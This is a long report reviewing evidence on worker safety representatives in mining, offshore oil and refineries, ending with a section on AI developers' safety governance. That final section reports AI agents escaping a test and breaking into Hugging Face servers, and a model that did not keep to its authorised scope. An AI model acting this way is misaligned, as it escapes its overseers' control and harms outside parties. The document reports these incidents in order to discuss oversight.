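The estimated injury rate at sites with fully union-chosen safety committees was no longer half the rate at sites where managers acted alone. It was now 4.5 injuries per 1,000 employees, against 5.1. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 34% fewer injuries to 20% more. Only one arrangement, found at just 12 sites, still differed from management alone by more than chance would explain.

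Nichols and colleagues blamed the number of variables in the original model. It had 42, or one for about every ten sites, and some industries had only a handful of sites. Slightly different choices about which sites to include could therefore change the results a great deal. For makers of office machinery, the estimated injury rate was 11.3 per 1,000 in the original study and 1.5 in the replication.

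They then tried a simpler model with three broad industries instead of 19, and grouped all the joint arrangements together to compare them with managers acting alone. The injury rate was 2.9 per 1,000 with a joint arrangement and 3.4 without, a reduction of about 15%, with an interval from 29% fewer injuries to 1% more. In the 1998 edition of the survey, which used a broader definition of injury, the same model gave 0.7 fewer injuries from a base of 16.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

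One further model did produce a large estimated effect, with 26 injuries per 1,000 under joint arrangements and 36 without them. It allowed for the possibility that injuries influence whether a workplace has a union or a committee. This required a variable that affects representation but has no separate effect on injuries. The researchers used average pay, which is a doubtful choice because employers may pay more for dangerous work. Both estimated rates were also far above the 16 injuries per 1,000 that the survey had recorded for manufacturing as a whole.

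Nichols and colleagues concluded that employers shouldn't leave safety to managers alone, but that the data couldn't support anything more precise. They had no obvious reason to want such a weak result. HSE, which paid for the project, had been citing the original figure. Nichols's co-author David Walters held a professorship named after the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and later led the union-funded research in Queensland.

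Other analyses of the 1998 survey had mixed results. Nichols and colleagues report that Hillage's team found more injuries at sites with non-union committees than at sites where managers acted alone. Robinson and Smallman found fewer injuries where unions appointed members to general committees, but more where unions appointed members to committees that dealt only with safety. Fenn and Ashby found that unions and joint arrangements were associated with more reported injuries and illnesses.

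The most favourable study, Litwin's *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (2000), found that unions tended to be in accident-prone workplaces and reduced injuries there. According to the TUC, he estimated that having a union present reduced injuries by 24%. However, Nichols and colleagues criticise him for using an unconventional method on a fraction of the available cases. If unions were causing the effect, one might also expect it to grow steadily as they became stronger, but it didn't.

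### How officials and unions used the number

The Health and Safety Commission, which then set policy for HSE, overstated the 1995 result when it drafted rules that year for consulting employees without union representatives. In its cost-benefit analysis, the Commission said that a representative without a committee reduced injuries by 33%, and assumed that employers who consulted workers directly would get a similar reduction. But the 33% was not statistically significant, and the study had no category for direct consultation.

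In 2003 the commission said that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% lower "than average", but the original comparison was with sites where managers acted alone. Those sites had 10.6 injuries per 1,000, and sites with union committees had 5.7 fewer, or 4.9. The average for manufacturing was 5.3, so the rate at sites with union committees was about 8% below average.

HSE published the failed replication in a 2005 report by Walters, Nichols and colleagues, but still claimed in its 2009 strategy that there was "strong evidence" that workplaces with unions and safety representatives were safer. The TUC's *The Union Effect* repeats the finding that injury rates were halved. It also cites the 2004 paper, but only for its conclusion that safety shouldn't be left to management, and adds that in 2007 the same researchers found significantly lower injury rates with union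 representation.

The TUC also lists companies whose injuries fell after they involved the union more closely. The chemical company Hickson and Welch did so after a fire, and its injuries fell by 70%. Heinz did so after three prosecutions, and its reportable accidents fell by more than half. Involving the union may have helped, but companies tend to start safety campaigns after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better whatever they do. The TUC also had no reason to list campaigns that failed.

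### Union and non-union coal mines in the United States

The strongest estimate from mining comes from Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013). Using data from 1993 to 2010, she compared union and non-union underground mines producing bituminous coal, the main type mined underground in the United States. Her main analysis covered 2,635 mines, 355 of which had a union for at least part of the period. A federal research institute funded the work.

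Union mines were on average more than three times as large as non-union mines and ten years older, and 31% of them used longwall mining, compared with 4% of non-union mines. Morantz therefore adjusted for size, age, productivity, mining method, region, the size of the controlling company, and each mine's recent injuries and penalties. Some of her models also included confidential government data on coal seams and reserves. She used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts of events that vary more than chance would produce, and measured injuries relative to hours worked.

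She paid particular attention to what she called traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations, burns and deep cuts. A doctor helped her choose these because they are visible and hard to dispute, so mine operators are less likely to leave them out of their reports. Union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines (95% interval 14% to 32%) and about 65% fewer deaths (29% to 83%).

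The other reported injuries, including strains and damage from repeated movements, were 35% more common at union mines, with an interval of about 22% to 50%. These injuries made up most of the total, so union mines reported about 15% more injuries overall but had fewer deaths.

Morantz thinks differences in reporting are the most likely explanation. Miners without a union may fear punishment for reporting a sore back, and may find it harder to prove that work caused it. Unions could also encourage exaggerated claims. Union miners were somewhat older, which might have affected how often they were hurt, but the age gap didn't change in step with the injury gap.

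The reduction in traumatic injuries was greatest in the largest quarter of mines, at about 30%, and there was no clear effect in the smaller half. Union mines had only 8% fewer traumatic injuries between 1993 and 1998, which could be due to chance, but more than 30% fewer in both of the later periods that Morantz examined. Most studies of the 1970s had found more injuries at union mines or no difference. Morantz still found a benefit when she applied one of the older methods to her own data, so the older methods alone probably don't explain the disagreement. She suggests that the miners' union may have needed years to train members to use their safety rights well.

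Government inspectors also spent more time at union mines. But the difference in inspection time was smaller at large mines, where the safety benefit was greatest, so extra inspection probably doesn't explain most of the benefit.

Outside researchers can't easily check Morantz's results because she was not allowed to share the data showing which mines had unions. Anyone who wants to repeat the study must request that data from the Department of Energy.

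### When the safer mine reports more injuries

An invented example shows how better reporting can hide an improvement in safety. Mines A and B each have 1,000 workers, but only mine B has safety representatives. Mine B has 25% fewer injuries of every kind than mine A, but its workers are more willing to report minor ones.

| | Mine A | Mine B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries that happen | 20 | 15 |
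| Minor injuries that happen | 100 | 75 |
| Serious injuries reported | 20 | 15 |
| Minor injuries reported | 40 | 60 |
| Total reported | 60 | 75 |

Mine B is safer but reports 25% more injuries, so an analyst who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the representatives had made it more dangerous. Comparing serious injuries would give the right answer. Morantz's results have the same pattern.

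This problem affects much of the other evidence. The British surveys asked managers for injury figures, and workers' compensation records include only injuries that someone claimed for. An increase in reported injuries after workers elect representatives may therefore be a good sign, but a company could use this argument to excuse a real increase. Looking at deaths and severe injuries separately is the best way to avoid both mistakes.

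### Dangerous workplaces and good managers

Workers may organise because their workplace is dangerous, which makes representatives look less effective than they are. Suppose a dangerous factory elects representatives and its injury rate falls from 20 to 15 per 1,000, while a safer factory without them stays at 5. A researcher who compared the two afterwards would find an injury rate three times as high at the factory with representatives.

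Morantz notes that nearly all earlier studies found unions more common in hazardous jobs. If that was true of coal mines, her estimates understate how much unions improve safety. But she also suggests that the operators who spend least on safety may be the best at keeping unions out. The most dangerous mines would then be non-union even if unions did nothing to improve safety. She knew of no research showing this, though the intimidation at the non-union Upper Big Branch mine makes it easy to imagine.

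Good management can also produce both representation and safety. Walters, Nichols and colleagues studied five chemical workplaces and found the best-developed consultation where managers already ran safety systematically. These sites had better accident records than the industry average. The consultation may have helped, but these managers would probably have had fewer accidents anyway.

Researchers can get around such differences by following the same workplace as it gains or loses a union. Morantz did this for 164 mines and found about 10% fewer traumatic injuries when they had a union, but the result was compatible with anything from 26% fewer to 9% more. Deaths were about 62% lower, a statistically significant difference. She put little weight on either figure because more than half of these mines had gone through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in production, around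 the time their union status changed.

### Changes in the law and close votes

A new law can give a better comparison, because it makes employers set up representation whether or not they want to. Ontario began requiring joint safety committees in many workplaces around 1980. Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996), in *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees*, examined what happened to lost-time accidents, meaning those that keep someone off work, using compensation records for individual firms from 1976 to 1989. (This is Vivienne Walters, not David Walters.)

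They found that lost-time accidents fell significantly where managers and workers had some sympathy for running safety jointly. Where either side resisted, requiring a committee seemed to have little effect. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a committee to control a hostile employer, though a representative with the power to stop work might do better than Ontario's advisory committees. Firms that welcomed the committees may also have been improving safety in other ways at the same time, which would bias the comparison with unwilling firms despite the change in the law.

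In the United States, a union usually wins the right to represent a workplace by getting a majority of votes in an election. A workplace where the union got 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it got 49%, but only the first gets a union. A regression discontinuity design compares workplaces just above and just below 50%, which comes close to an experiment.

Sojourner and Yang used this method in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, with national election records and safety inspection records from 1985 onwards. After a narrow union win, government inspectors visited more often, cited more violations and proposed larger penalties, and workers' representatives accompanied them on a larger share of visits. These are effects on enforcement, and more citations don't necessarily mean that a workplace became safer or more dangerous.

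There is some reason to expect fewer injuries as a result. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, reviewed studies of inspections and found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to a citation or penalty. The mere possibility of an inspection was less effective. Together, the two findings suggest that unions can prevent injuries by bringing in inspectors, but measuring injuries directly would provide better evidence.

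In an earlier version of the research, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (2014), Sojourner tried to estimate the effect of unionization on deaths and found no clear effect. He suggested that either unions made little difference or his measure of deaths was too inaccurate to show one.

The close-vote method is also limited to workplaces where support for the union was evenly divided. A union that barely won may be slow to negotiate a contract and may struggle to find volunteers for safety work. The American results may therefore be weak evidence about Queensland's strongly unionised mines.

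### Disasters are too rare to count

Representatives in hazardous industries are partly meant to prevent explosions and other disasters, which are much harder to study than ordinary injuries. Suppose mines without representatives have one disaster per 2,000 mine-years (a mine-year is one mine operating for one year) and representatives halve that rate. A researcher with 10,000 mine-years of records for each group would expect to find five disasters in mines without representatives and 2.5 in mines with them.

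The actual numbers would vary by chance. If disasters occur independently, the mines with representatives would have roughly a 23% chance of having at least as many disasters as the others, even though their true risk is half as high. A conventional statistical test would detect the benefit less than one time in ten. The researcher would need about 100,000 mine-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

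No country's mines could supply 100,000 mine-years of data within a useful period. Morantz's analysis of deaths covered nearly all the underground bituminous coal mines in the United States for up to 18 years, yet it had only about 11,000 mine-years, of which about 1,450 were at union mines. Queensland has about 40 coal mines and would need 2,500 years to supply 100,000 mine-years. It also has no comparable mines where workers lack the right to representatives.

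Counting deaths instead of disasters gives larger numbers, but a single explosion can still change the result. Morantz counted 75 deaths at union mines and 278 at non-union mines. The explosion at Upper Big Branch, which happened during her study period, killed 29 people, equal to about a tenth of the non-union total.

Ordinary injury rates are an unreliable guide to explosion risk, because a mine can reduce hand injuries with better guards on its machines while its methane drainage gets worse. Union mines had fewer broken bones, and they may also have been less likely to explode, since the same representatives check both machinery and gas readings. Evidence about near misses, such as how often gas exceeded its limit and how quickly managers responded, would be more relevant, though it depends heavily on honest reporting.

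### Unions, committees and representatives

Most of these studies can't isolate the effect of safety representatives. Morantz compared mines with and without a union, but the union also trained miners, helped them challenge managers and accompanied government inspectors. Its contract with many employers let mine-level safety committees shut down hazardous sections in extreme cases. Any of these could explain the lower injury rates, and so could better pay if it helped union mines keep experienced miners.

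Miners at union and non-union mines had the same federal right to designate a representative, so that right alone can't explain the benefit Morantz found. An earlier study she cites found that miners at union mines were more likely to use it, which suggests that a right to representation may do little where nobody organises the workers to use it.

The same problem affects the wider literature. The TUC cites a 2015 study of more than 40,000 construction firms in Ontario, where unionised workers reported 23% fewer injuries that needed time off. The study compared unionised firms with non-unionised firms, and the two groups may also do different work. The British surveys compared types of committee, and the Ontario law study tested a requirement to have one.

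The 1995 British study included a group of 46 sites with a worker representative but no committee. Of all these comparisons, this one is the closest to the safety representative's role. The estimated effect ranged from 61% fewer injuries to 15% more, and in the replication it ranged from 6% fewer to 44% more. Neither result is precise enough to show whether representatives helped, and the survey did not record what powers, training or time they had.

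### When committees work

Earlier Canadian research, described in Ostry and Yassi's study of training for committee members, found that workplaces with equal numbers of union and management members on their committees had fewer injuries and were better at solving problems. It also found that committees worked better when their members had more training and information. O'Grady, who reviewed that research, concluded that having a committee doesn't necessarily reduce injuries and that members' training was the critical issue.

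*Effectiveness of joint health and safety committees* (Yassi, Lockhart and colleagues, 2013) is a realist review. This method looks for patterns in how an arrangement works, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than averaging the results of many studies into a single number. The team found 31 studies of joint committees and discussed them with experts from government, employers and unions across Canada. WorkSafeBC funded the project.

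Yassi and colleagues found that committees were more likely to be effective when they had:

- adequate information, education and training;
- a suitable mix of members;
- committed senior managers;
- a clear and broad mandate, with real power to carry it out from legislation, a union or both.

They gave most weight to the last of these. A committee that can discuss only protective equipment can't do much about production targets or staffing, however well trained its members are. A legislature can also give committees a mandate and power more easily than it can give them committed managers.

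These conditions match what the Ontario law study found about willing managers, but neither study shows what would happen if a government or company deliberately created them. Committed managers, for example, may also prevent accidents in ways that don't involve a committee. The review also found little detailed evidence about how to put the conditions into practice, such as how much training is enough. Yassi and colleagues called for studies in which researchers change how committees work and measure the results.

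The table below compares the main studies. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues | 432 British factories, 1990: fully union-chosen safety committee or managers alone | Injuries | About half as many (20% to 71% fewer) | Too many variables for the number of sites; the replication failed |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 data | 436 British factories: any joint arrangement or managers alone | Injuries | 15% fewer (29% fewer to 1% more) | Combines very different arrangements |
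| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data | 288 British factories: same comparison | Injuries | About 4% fewer (19% fewer to 12% more) | Small sample; combines very different arrangements |
| Litwin | British workplaces, 1998: union or no union | Injuries | 24% fewer, according to the TUC | Unconventional method on a fraction of the cases |
| Morantz | 2,635 American coal mines, 1993–2010: union or no union | Traumatic injuries and deaths | 24% fewer injuries (14% to 32%); 65% fewer deaths (29% to 83%) | Mines and miners may differ in ways she couldn't measure |
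| Lewchuk and colleagues | Ontario firms, 1976–1989: before and after committees became compulsory | Lost-time accidents | Fewer where both sides accepted joint control; little effect elsewhere | Willing firms may have been improving anyway |
| Sojourner and Yang | American workplaces: narrow union win or narrow loss | Inspections, violations and penalties | More of each after a win | Measures enforcement, not injuries |
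| Sojourner | American workplaces: narrow union win or narrow loss | Deaths | No clear effect | Possibly very inaccurate measure of deaths |

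## Offshore oil, refineries and chemical plants

A miner can see a cracked roof or read a gas detector. On an oil platform or in a refinery, the worst accident may result from a decision made years earlier, such as which steel an engineer chose for a pipe. Nobody can find a mistake like that by walking round the site, and the plant may run without trouble for a long time before it causes an accident. Representatives who only inspect the site will find leaking valves and blocked exits, but may miss design mistakes that could kill everyone there.

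WorkSafe's review of worker participation describes some arrangements that give workers a say in high-level decisions and others that limit that say to individual tasks, where it often matters little. To reduce major hazards in these industries, representatives need a say in how a company designs and changes its plant. Britain, Norway, California and France have tried to give them that say.

### Piper Alpha and elected representatives offshore

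On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one without knowing the valve was missing. Gas liquids leaked and exploded.

A good representative might have noticed that crews on different shifts weren't telling each other about unfinished repairs. But the leak became a catastrophe largely because of Piper Alpha's design. Occidental, the operator, had built the platform for oil and later added gas equipment near the control room. The walls between the sections could hold back fire but not an explosion. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil after the fire started, and the heat burst the large gas pipelines connected to Piper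 Alpha.

Offshore workers had no legal right to safety representatives at the time, because the 1977 regulations applied only on land. The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* less than a year after the disaster, and they took effect that September. Workers on an installation can elect representatives from among themselves, whether or not their employer recognises a union. The representatives have legal powers and paid time off for the role, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*. The installation's manager must consult them and give them information, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999).

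Electing safety representatives suited the North Sea because most people on a platform worked for contractors and few companies there recognised unions. Elected representatives offshore can carry out inspections, unlike those on land.

Unions still wanted to appoint the representatives. A contractor's employee who complained might not be asked back to the platform, and the unions argued that an elected representative without union support could do little about it. In his 1990 report, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, accepted that union backing could help representatives resist pressure, but he wanted to see how the new elections worked before recommending a change.

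The government then kept elections by the whole workforce. According to Hansard, Lord Cavendish told the House of Lords that Cullen had endorsed the government's approach to making and reviewing the regulations. Lord Dean, who had asked the question, replied that this did not match what he had heard. In 1992 Parliament passed a law to protect offshore representatives from victimisation.

### What representatives could add to a safety case

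Cullen's inquiry also led to a new way of regulating platforms. Inspectors had previously enforced the same rigid rules on every installation, as Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991) explains. Operators now had to identify all the hazards on their own platforms and show that they could run the platforms safely.

A safety case is the operator's documented argument that an installation is safe enough to run. The operator describes the platform and identifies the accidents that could kill many people. It estimates how likely each accident is and what its effects would be, and explains how the design, equipment and management will keep the risk down. The inspectorate then decides whether to accept the argument. Operators needed an accepted safety case before they could run an installation, and they finished introducing the system in November 1995, according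 to Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

Operators must also consult safety representatives when they prepare or revise a safety case. In principle, this lets representatives question the justification for running the whole platform, which goes far beyond what they could do through inspections. For example, an operator might assume that everyone can reach a protected refuge within ten minutes, while a representative knows that scaffolding often blocks one of the stairways. But if the operator's argument depends on a computer model of a gas cloud explosion, few representatives could judge the model's quality.

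It isn't clear how often representatives have changed a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) drew on five studies, but it appeared in the year operators finished introducing the system, too early to judge the system's effect on major accidents.

Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995) interviewed a small sample of offshore workers about safety cases and safety representatives. They also examined an industry campaign to cut costs, which might have affected how freely workers spoke up. The interviews can show whether those workers trusted the system, but the sample is too small to establish how much representatives influenced the engineering.

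It would be more useful to compare drafts of a safety case from before and after consultation and see which changes the representatives had asked for. Since 2005, operators have had to summarise in the safety case how they consulted the representatives, so there is some record, although the operator writes it.

### Norway's negotiated system

Norwegian offshore workers elect safety delegates, who have the same power to halt dangerous work as delegates on land. Unions and employers also meet the regulator in a national Safety Forum and discuss draft regulations with it. Unions can therefore influence a design standard before a company starts planning a platform. For example, if delegates on several platforms report the same problem with an escape route, their unions can ask for a rule that covers all of them.

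The regulator regularly surveys offshore workers about safety, including whether delegates do a good job. The answers help to show whether colleagues trust the delegates, but a trusted delegate may not have changed any technical decisions.

After the oil price fell in 2014, oil companies in Norway cut jobs and spending, and unions and employers disagreed about whether safety was getting worse. In 2017 a working group of employers, unions and officials concluded that safety was still good overall but that cooperation between them had become harder. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised the regulator for doing too little to make sure companies corrected the faults it had found.

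The auditor general's criticism matters to delegates because they rely on the regulator when a company won't listen. The Norwegian system may also be hard to copy elsewhere. WorkSafe notes that many successful schemes come from northern European countries with a culture of cooperation at work that New Zealand lacks. Another country could give delegates the same legal powers fairly quickly, but it couldn't create that culture by passing a law.

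### Permission to stop on the Deepwater Horizon

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had stop-work authority. On 20 April 2010, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure in the well and checked whether it rose again.

The pressure did rise, a sign that the cement had failed, but the people running the test accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading. They took another reading from a different pipe, saw no pressure and decided that the well had passed. The crew then used seawater to replace the heavier drilling fluid that was holding back the oil and gas. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

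Permission to stop work did little good because the people who saw the warning thought they had found an explanation for it, and most others on board never saw it. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for carrying out or interpreting the test. Fear may also have mattered. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of participating crew members thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

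An elected representative on the rig could easily have missed the same warning. A better chance to catch the problem came in the days before the test, when BP changed its plan for closing the well several times without formally assessing the risks. If the company had been required to review each change with the crew and an independent specialist, somebody might have asked what a failed test would look like. California requires such reviews at its refineries.

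### A change review at a California refinery

In August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, after sulphur in the hot oil had corroded the steel. The fire endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 local people sought medical attention. In 2017 the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board adopted a stricter rule for managing major hazards at refineries. *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, from the California Department of Industrial Relations, contains the full text of the rule.

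Under the rule, employees and their representatives take part in hazard analyses, reviews of changes and investigations of serious incidents. A union can choose which employees take part. If there is no union, the employer must consult the staff about how to select representatives.

Representatives can see all the documents the employer produces or collects under the rule, including those containing trade secrets, though the employer can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

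Suppose a refinery wants to start processing a cheaper crude oil that contains more sulphur. Managers first have to decide whether this is a "major change", meaning one that takes the process outside its safe operating limits or makes an existing hazard worse. More sulphur can speed up corrosion, so the new oil would probably qualify. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification doesn't count as a change.

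The refinery must record the technical reasons for the change, its possible effects on safety, the procedures it would alter, how long it would take and who has to authorise it. Before anyone approves the change, a team has to examine how the new oil could damage the equipment. The team needs expertise in engineering, pipe inspection, corrosion and how the unit operates. It might find that the oil would wear away one section of pipe much faster than the refinery had assumed.

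A hazard-control team then looks for the safest way to deal with this. It must include at least one operator who currently works on the unit. The team has to consider possible measures in a fixed order:

1. Remove the hazard, for example by refusing oil above a certain sulphur level.
2. Reduce it through the design, perhaps with pipes made of steel that resists this kind of corrosion.
3. Add physical barriers that work without anyone or anything having to act.
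4. Add alarms or automatic shutdowns.
5. Rely on procedures, such as more frequent inspections.

The team must remove or reduce the hazard as far as is feasible before it relies on the later measures, so it can't recommend extra inspections just because they are cheaper than new pipes. The refinery must also consider relevant human factors, such as whether it has enough operators and how tired they are.

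The team has 90 days after developing its recommendations to finish a report that explains them. Most of the consultation laws described so far would then let managers reject the recommendations freely, but a California refinery can reject one only if it can show in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, that the recommendation isn't relevant to major hazards or that it isn't feasible. Cost alone doesn't make a recommendation infeasible. The refinery can choose a different safeguard if it would protect people at least as well.

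If managers change or reject a recommendation, they must let the team comment, record any written comments and explain their final decision to the team. They must also train the affected workers before the change takes effect. Employees and their representatives then take part in a safety review before start-up.

A refinery that accepts a recommendation doesn't always have to act on it immediately. It generally has up to 30 months for work that doesn't require a shutdown, and other work can wait until the next scheduled shutdown. Major hazards need prompt action, but temporary safeguards are enough until a permanent repair is possible.

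This process gives employees more influence than consultation does. It goes further than Ontario's requirement to give reasons, because it limits which reasons are acceptable. However, these limits protect only the team's recommendations, not an individual representative's. If the team's engineers prefer the cheaper pipes, the operator who disagrees cannot veto that choice.

The rule gives the power to shut down a unit to the qualified operator in charge of it, not to a representative. Other employees can recommend a shutdown, and they can refuse tasks that could reasonably kill or seriously harm someone. The refinery must record each shutdown recommendation.

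Employees also take part in staffing decisions, which Queensland's mine representatives usually left to other union officials. A team must assess the effects on safety before a refinery cuts staffing or lengthens shifts for more than 90 days in jobs such as operations and maintenance.

### Has the California rule worked?

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says refineries had complied with the 2017 rule, "with significant improvements in safety performance". It gives no figures to support this and adds that refineries were still having significant accidents and disruptions. An explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery in October 2025 shook nearby neighbourhoods.

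Even a clear fall in accidents wouldn't show that employee participation had caused it. The same rule introduced corrosion reviews and stricter investigations, and either could prevent a fire. A better test would be to track individual recommendations to see which ones came from operators, whether managers accepted them and how long the work took. The refineries should have many of these records already, because the rule requires them to document their decisions.

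Some refineries allegedly kept workers out of process safety management. The United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management* gives the union's account of cases in which state inspectors proposed penalties. At its Richmond refinery, site of the 2012 fire, Chevron allegedly withheld documents and prevented workers chosen by the union from joining safety teams. The proposed penalties totaled $370, which is unlikely to worry an oil company. At El Segundo, inspectors proposed $57,470 for several alleged violations, including a failure to involve experienced staff in evaluating a temporary pump.

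### The dispute over effective participation

In 2019, the Western States Petroleum Association, the main oil lobby in California, sued to block the rule. It argued that parts of it were unclear and that federal labour law prevented the state from giving unions the right to choose participants. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 584 Board Staff Evaluation* (2021) considered a request to define effective participation as "the timely invitation of designated employee representative" to the activity.

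In a 2024 settlement, state agencies agreed to propose a similar change. An employer would provide effective participation by giving advance notice of an activity and considering what the participants said. The employer wouldn't have to wait if a union failed to choose a representative or the representative didn't turn up. Unions would also lose their automatic right to choose participants. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) compares the existing and proposed wording.

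*Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in a newspaper sympathetic to unions, reported that the board unanimously rejected the changes on 18 September 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026) also reported the decision. The proposal would still have let workers take part in safety reviews, although Gruenberg wrote that the settlement would have barred them. The danger was instead that participation could become a formality, as consultation had in New South Wales's metal mines, because managers could have met their duty merely by inviting workers and listening to them.

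The companies had some reasonable concerns. A union could delay a review by not naming anyone to join it. The companies also wanted representatives to be on site and qualified for the task. Someone who operates the unit every day may well understand it better than a union official from elsewhere. But requiring representatives to be on site would have excluded anyone like the industry representatives in Australian coal mining, who don't depend on the site for their jobs.

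The dispute probably isn't over. A bill to put the participation rules into state law passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly on 31 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026). The oil association says it can resume its lawsuit if the agencies don't adopt the agreed changes. LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* reports that California's environmental agency had already amended its own refinery rules, including those on worker participation. Refineries may therefore have to follow two different versions of the participation rules.

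### Outside experts in France

On 21 September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse, France, killing 31 people and injuring thousands. A law passed in July 2003 strengthened the existing health and safety committees at the most hazardous industrial sites. Employers had to consult the committee when they applied for an operating permit and before they gave certain hazardous work to contractors. Contractors and their workers joined an enlarged committee, and worker representatives received more paid time for the role.

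The law also let these committees call in an expert on industrial hazards at the employer's expense. This addressed a weakness of the British safety case, where representatives can comment on an explosion model but may not be able to check it. An expert chosen by the committee could examine the calculations and explain the company's assumptions in plain language.

In 2017 the government merged the safety committees with works councils and other staff bodies. Hazardous sites must still have a health and safety commission, but it only prepares work for the merged committee. Only the merged committee can appoint an expert or give a formal opinion, and it also deals with company finances, redundancies and much else.

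The merged committee also usually has to pay 20% of the cost of an expert's report on a major change to working conditions. Under the old system, the employer paid all of it. A committee with a small budget may therefore hesitate to ask for a report, especially before anyone knows whether there is a problem.

An official evaluation in 2021 found that the merged committees often had overloaded agendas and that health and safety could suffer as a result. It covered French employers generally, so it doesn't show that chemical plants became more dangerous. But a crowded agenda is a particular concern at hazardous sites, because a technical problem there can be serious long before it injures anyone.

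### Expertise and time

Workers in these industries sometimes know more about a technical danger than their managers do. Before the 2012 Richmond fire, Chevron workers had raised concerns about the kind of corrosion that caused it. Some had written industry papers on the subject and helped develop the industry's recommended practice. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, found that managers largely ignored the concerns, according to a legislative analysis reproduced by CalMatters.

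The Chemical Safety Board later reviewed four major accidents, including the Richmond fire, and found inadequate worker participation in all four. As with the mine explosions of 2010, this doesn't prove that participation would have prevented them. But at Richmond, at least, the workers had the expertise and lacked a way to make managers act on it. The 2017 rule would have required managers to justify rejecting a review team's advice to replace the pipe.

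An operator on a review team usually won't be a corrosion specialist. Walters and colleagues studied British safety representatives and found that effective representation depended partly on good communication between representatives and the workers they represent. A representative who can show a report to colleagues before a meeting may find someone who knows that its corrosion estimate is wrong. Confidentiality agreements that stop the representative from sharing the report can make this harder.

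Safety representatives need an outside specialist for some technical questions. Workers on Piper Alpha's night shift could have explained how they learned about unfinished repairs, but few could have calculated whether a wall would survive an explosion. A representative can still ask who did the calculation and what happens if it is wrong, but without an expert, the representative may have to take the company's answer on trust.

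Finding time to take part is also a problem. A California refinery must repeat its main hazard studies for each process at least every five years, and do more whenever it plans a major change. Operators who join the study teams need someone to cover their shifts. Offshore representatives often work for two or three weeks and then go home for a similar period, so they may be ashore when engineers discuss a change.

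Advance notice helps only if representatives have enough time to read the documents and get advice. A representative who first sees a 300-page study on the morning of the meeting can contribute very little. An expert also needs to start work before the company orders the equipment, because correcting a design mistake later may mean replacing pipes the company has already paid for.

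## How AI developers' staff press safety concerns now

A California refinery that rejects a safety team's recommendation must show in writing that the advice was mistaken, irrelevant or unworkable. At AI developers, managers run the procedures for judging whether a model is safe. Staff who disagree can report a concern, go public, resign or organise, and employees of the leading companies did all four in 2026.

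### Who decides on a release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group made up of internal safety leaders. Before the company makes a trained model available outside or uses it widely inside, the group checks whether the safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

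OpenAI has since added checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its release to customers. The company has also begun to use safety cases. Offshore oil operators must consult elected representatives on theirs. OpenAI's researchers may do much of the work on its safety cases, but they do it as part of their jobs, not as representatives chosen by their colleagues.

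Staff outside management have a small formal role. The 2025 framework lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But a summary leaves out much of the evidence, and asking for one doesn't delay a release.

The 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left safety decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left approval to the company's internal governance bodies. Neither document provided for elected staff representatives.

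Management also decided on the 2026 pauses. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company then paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It later shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security.

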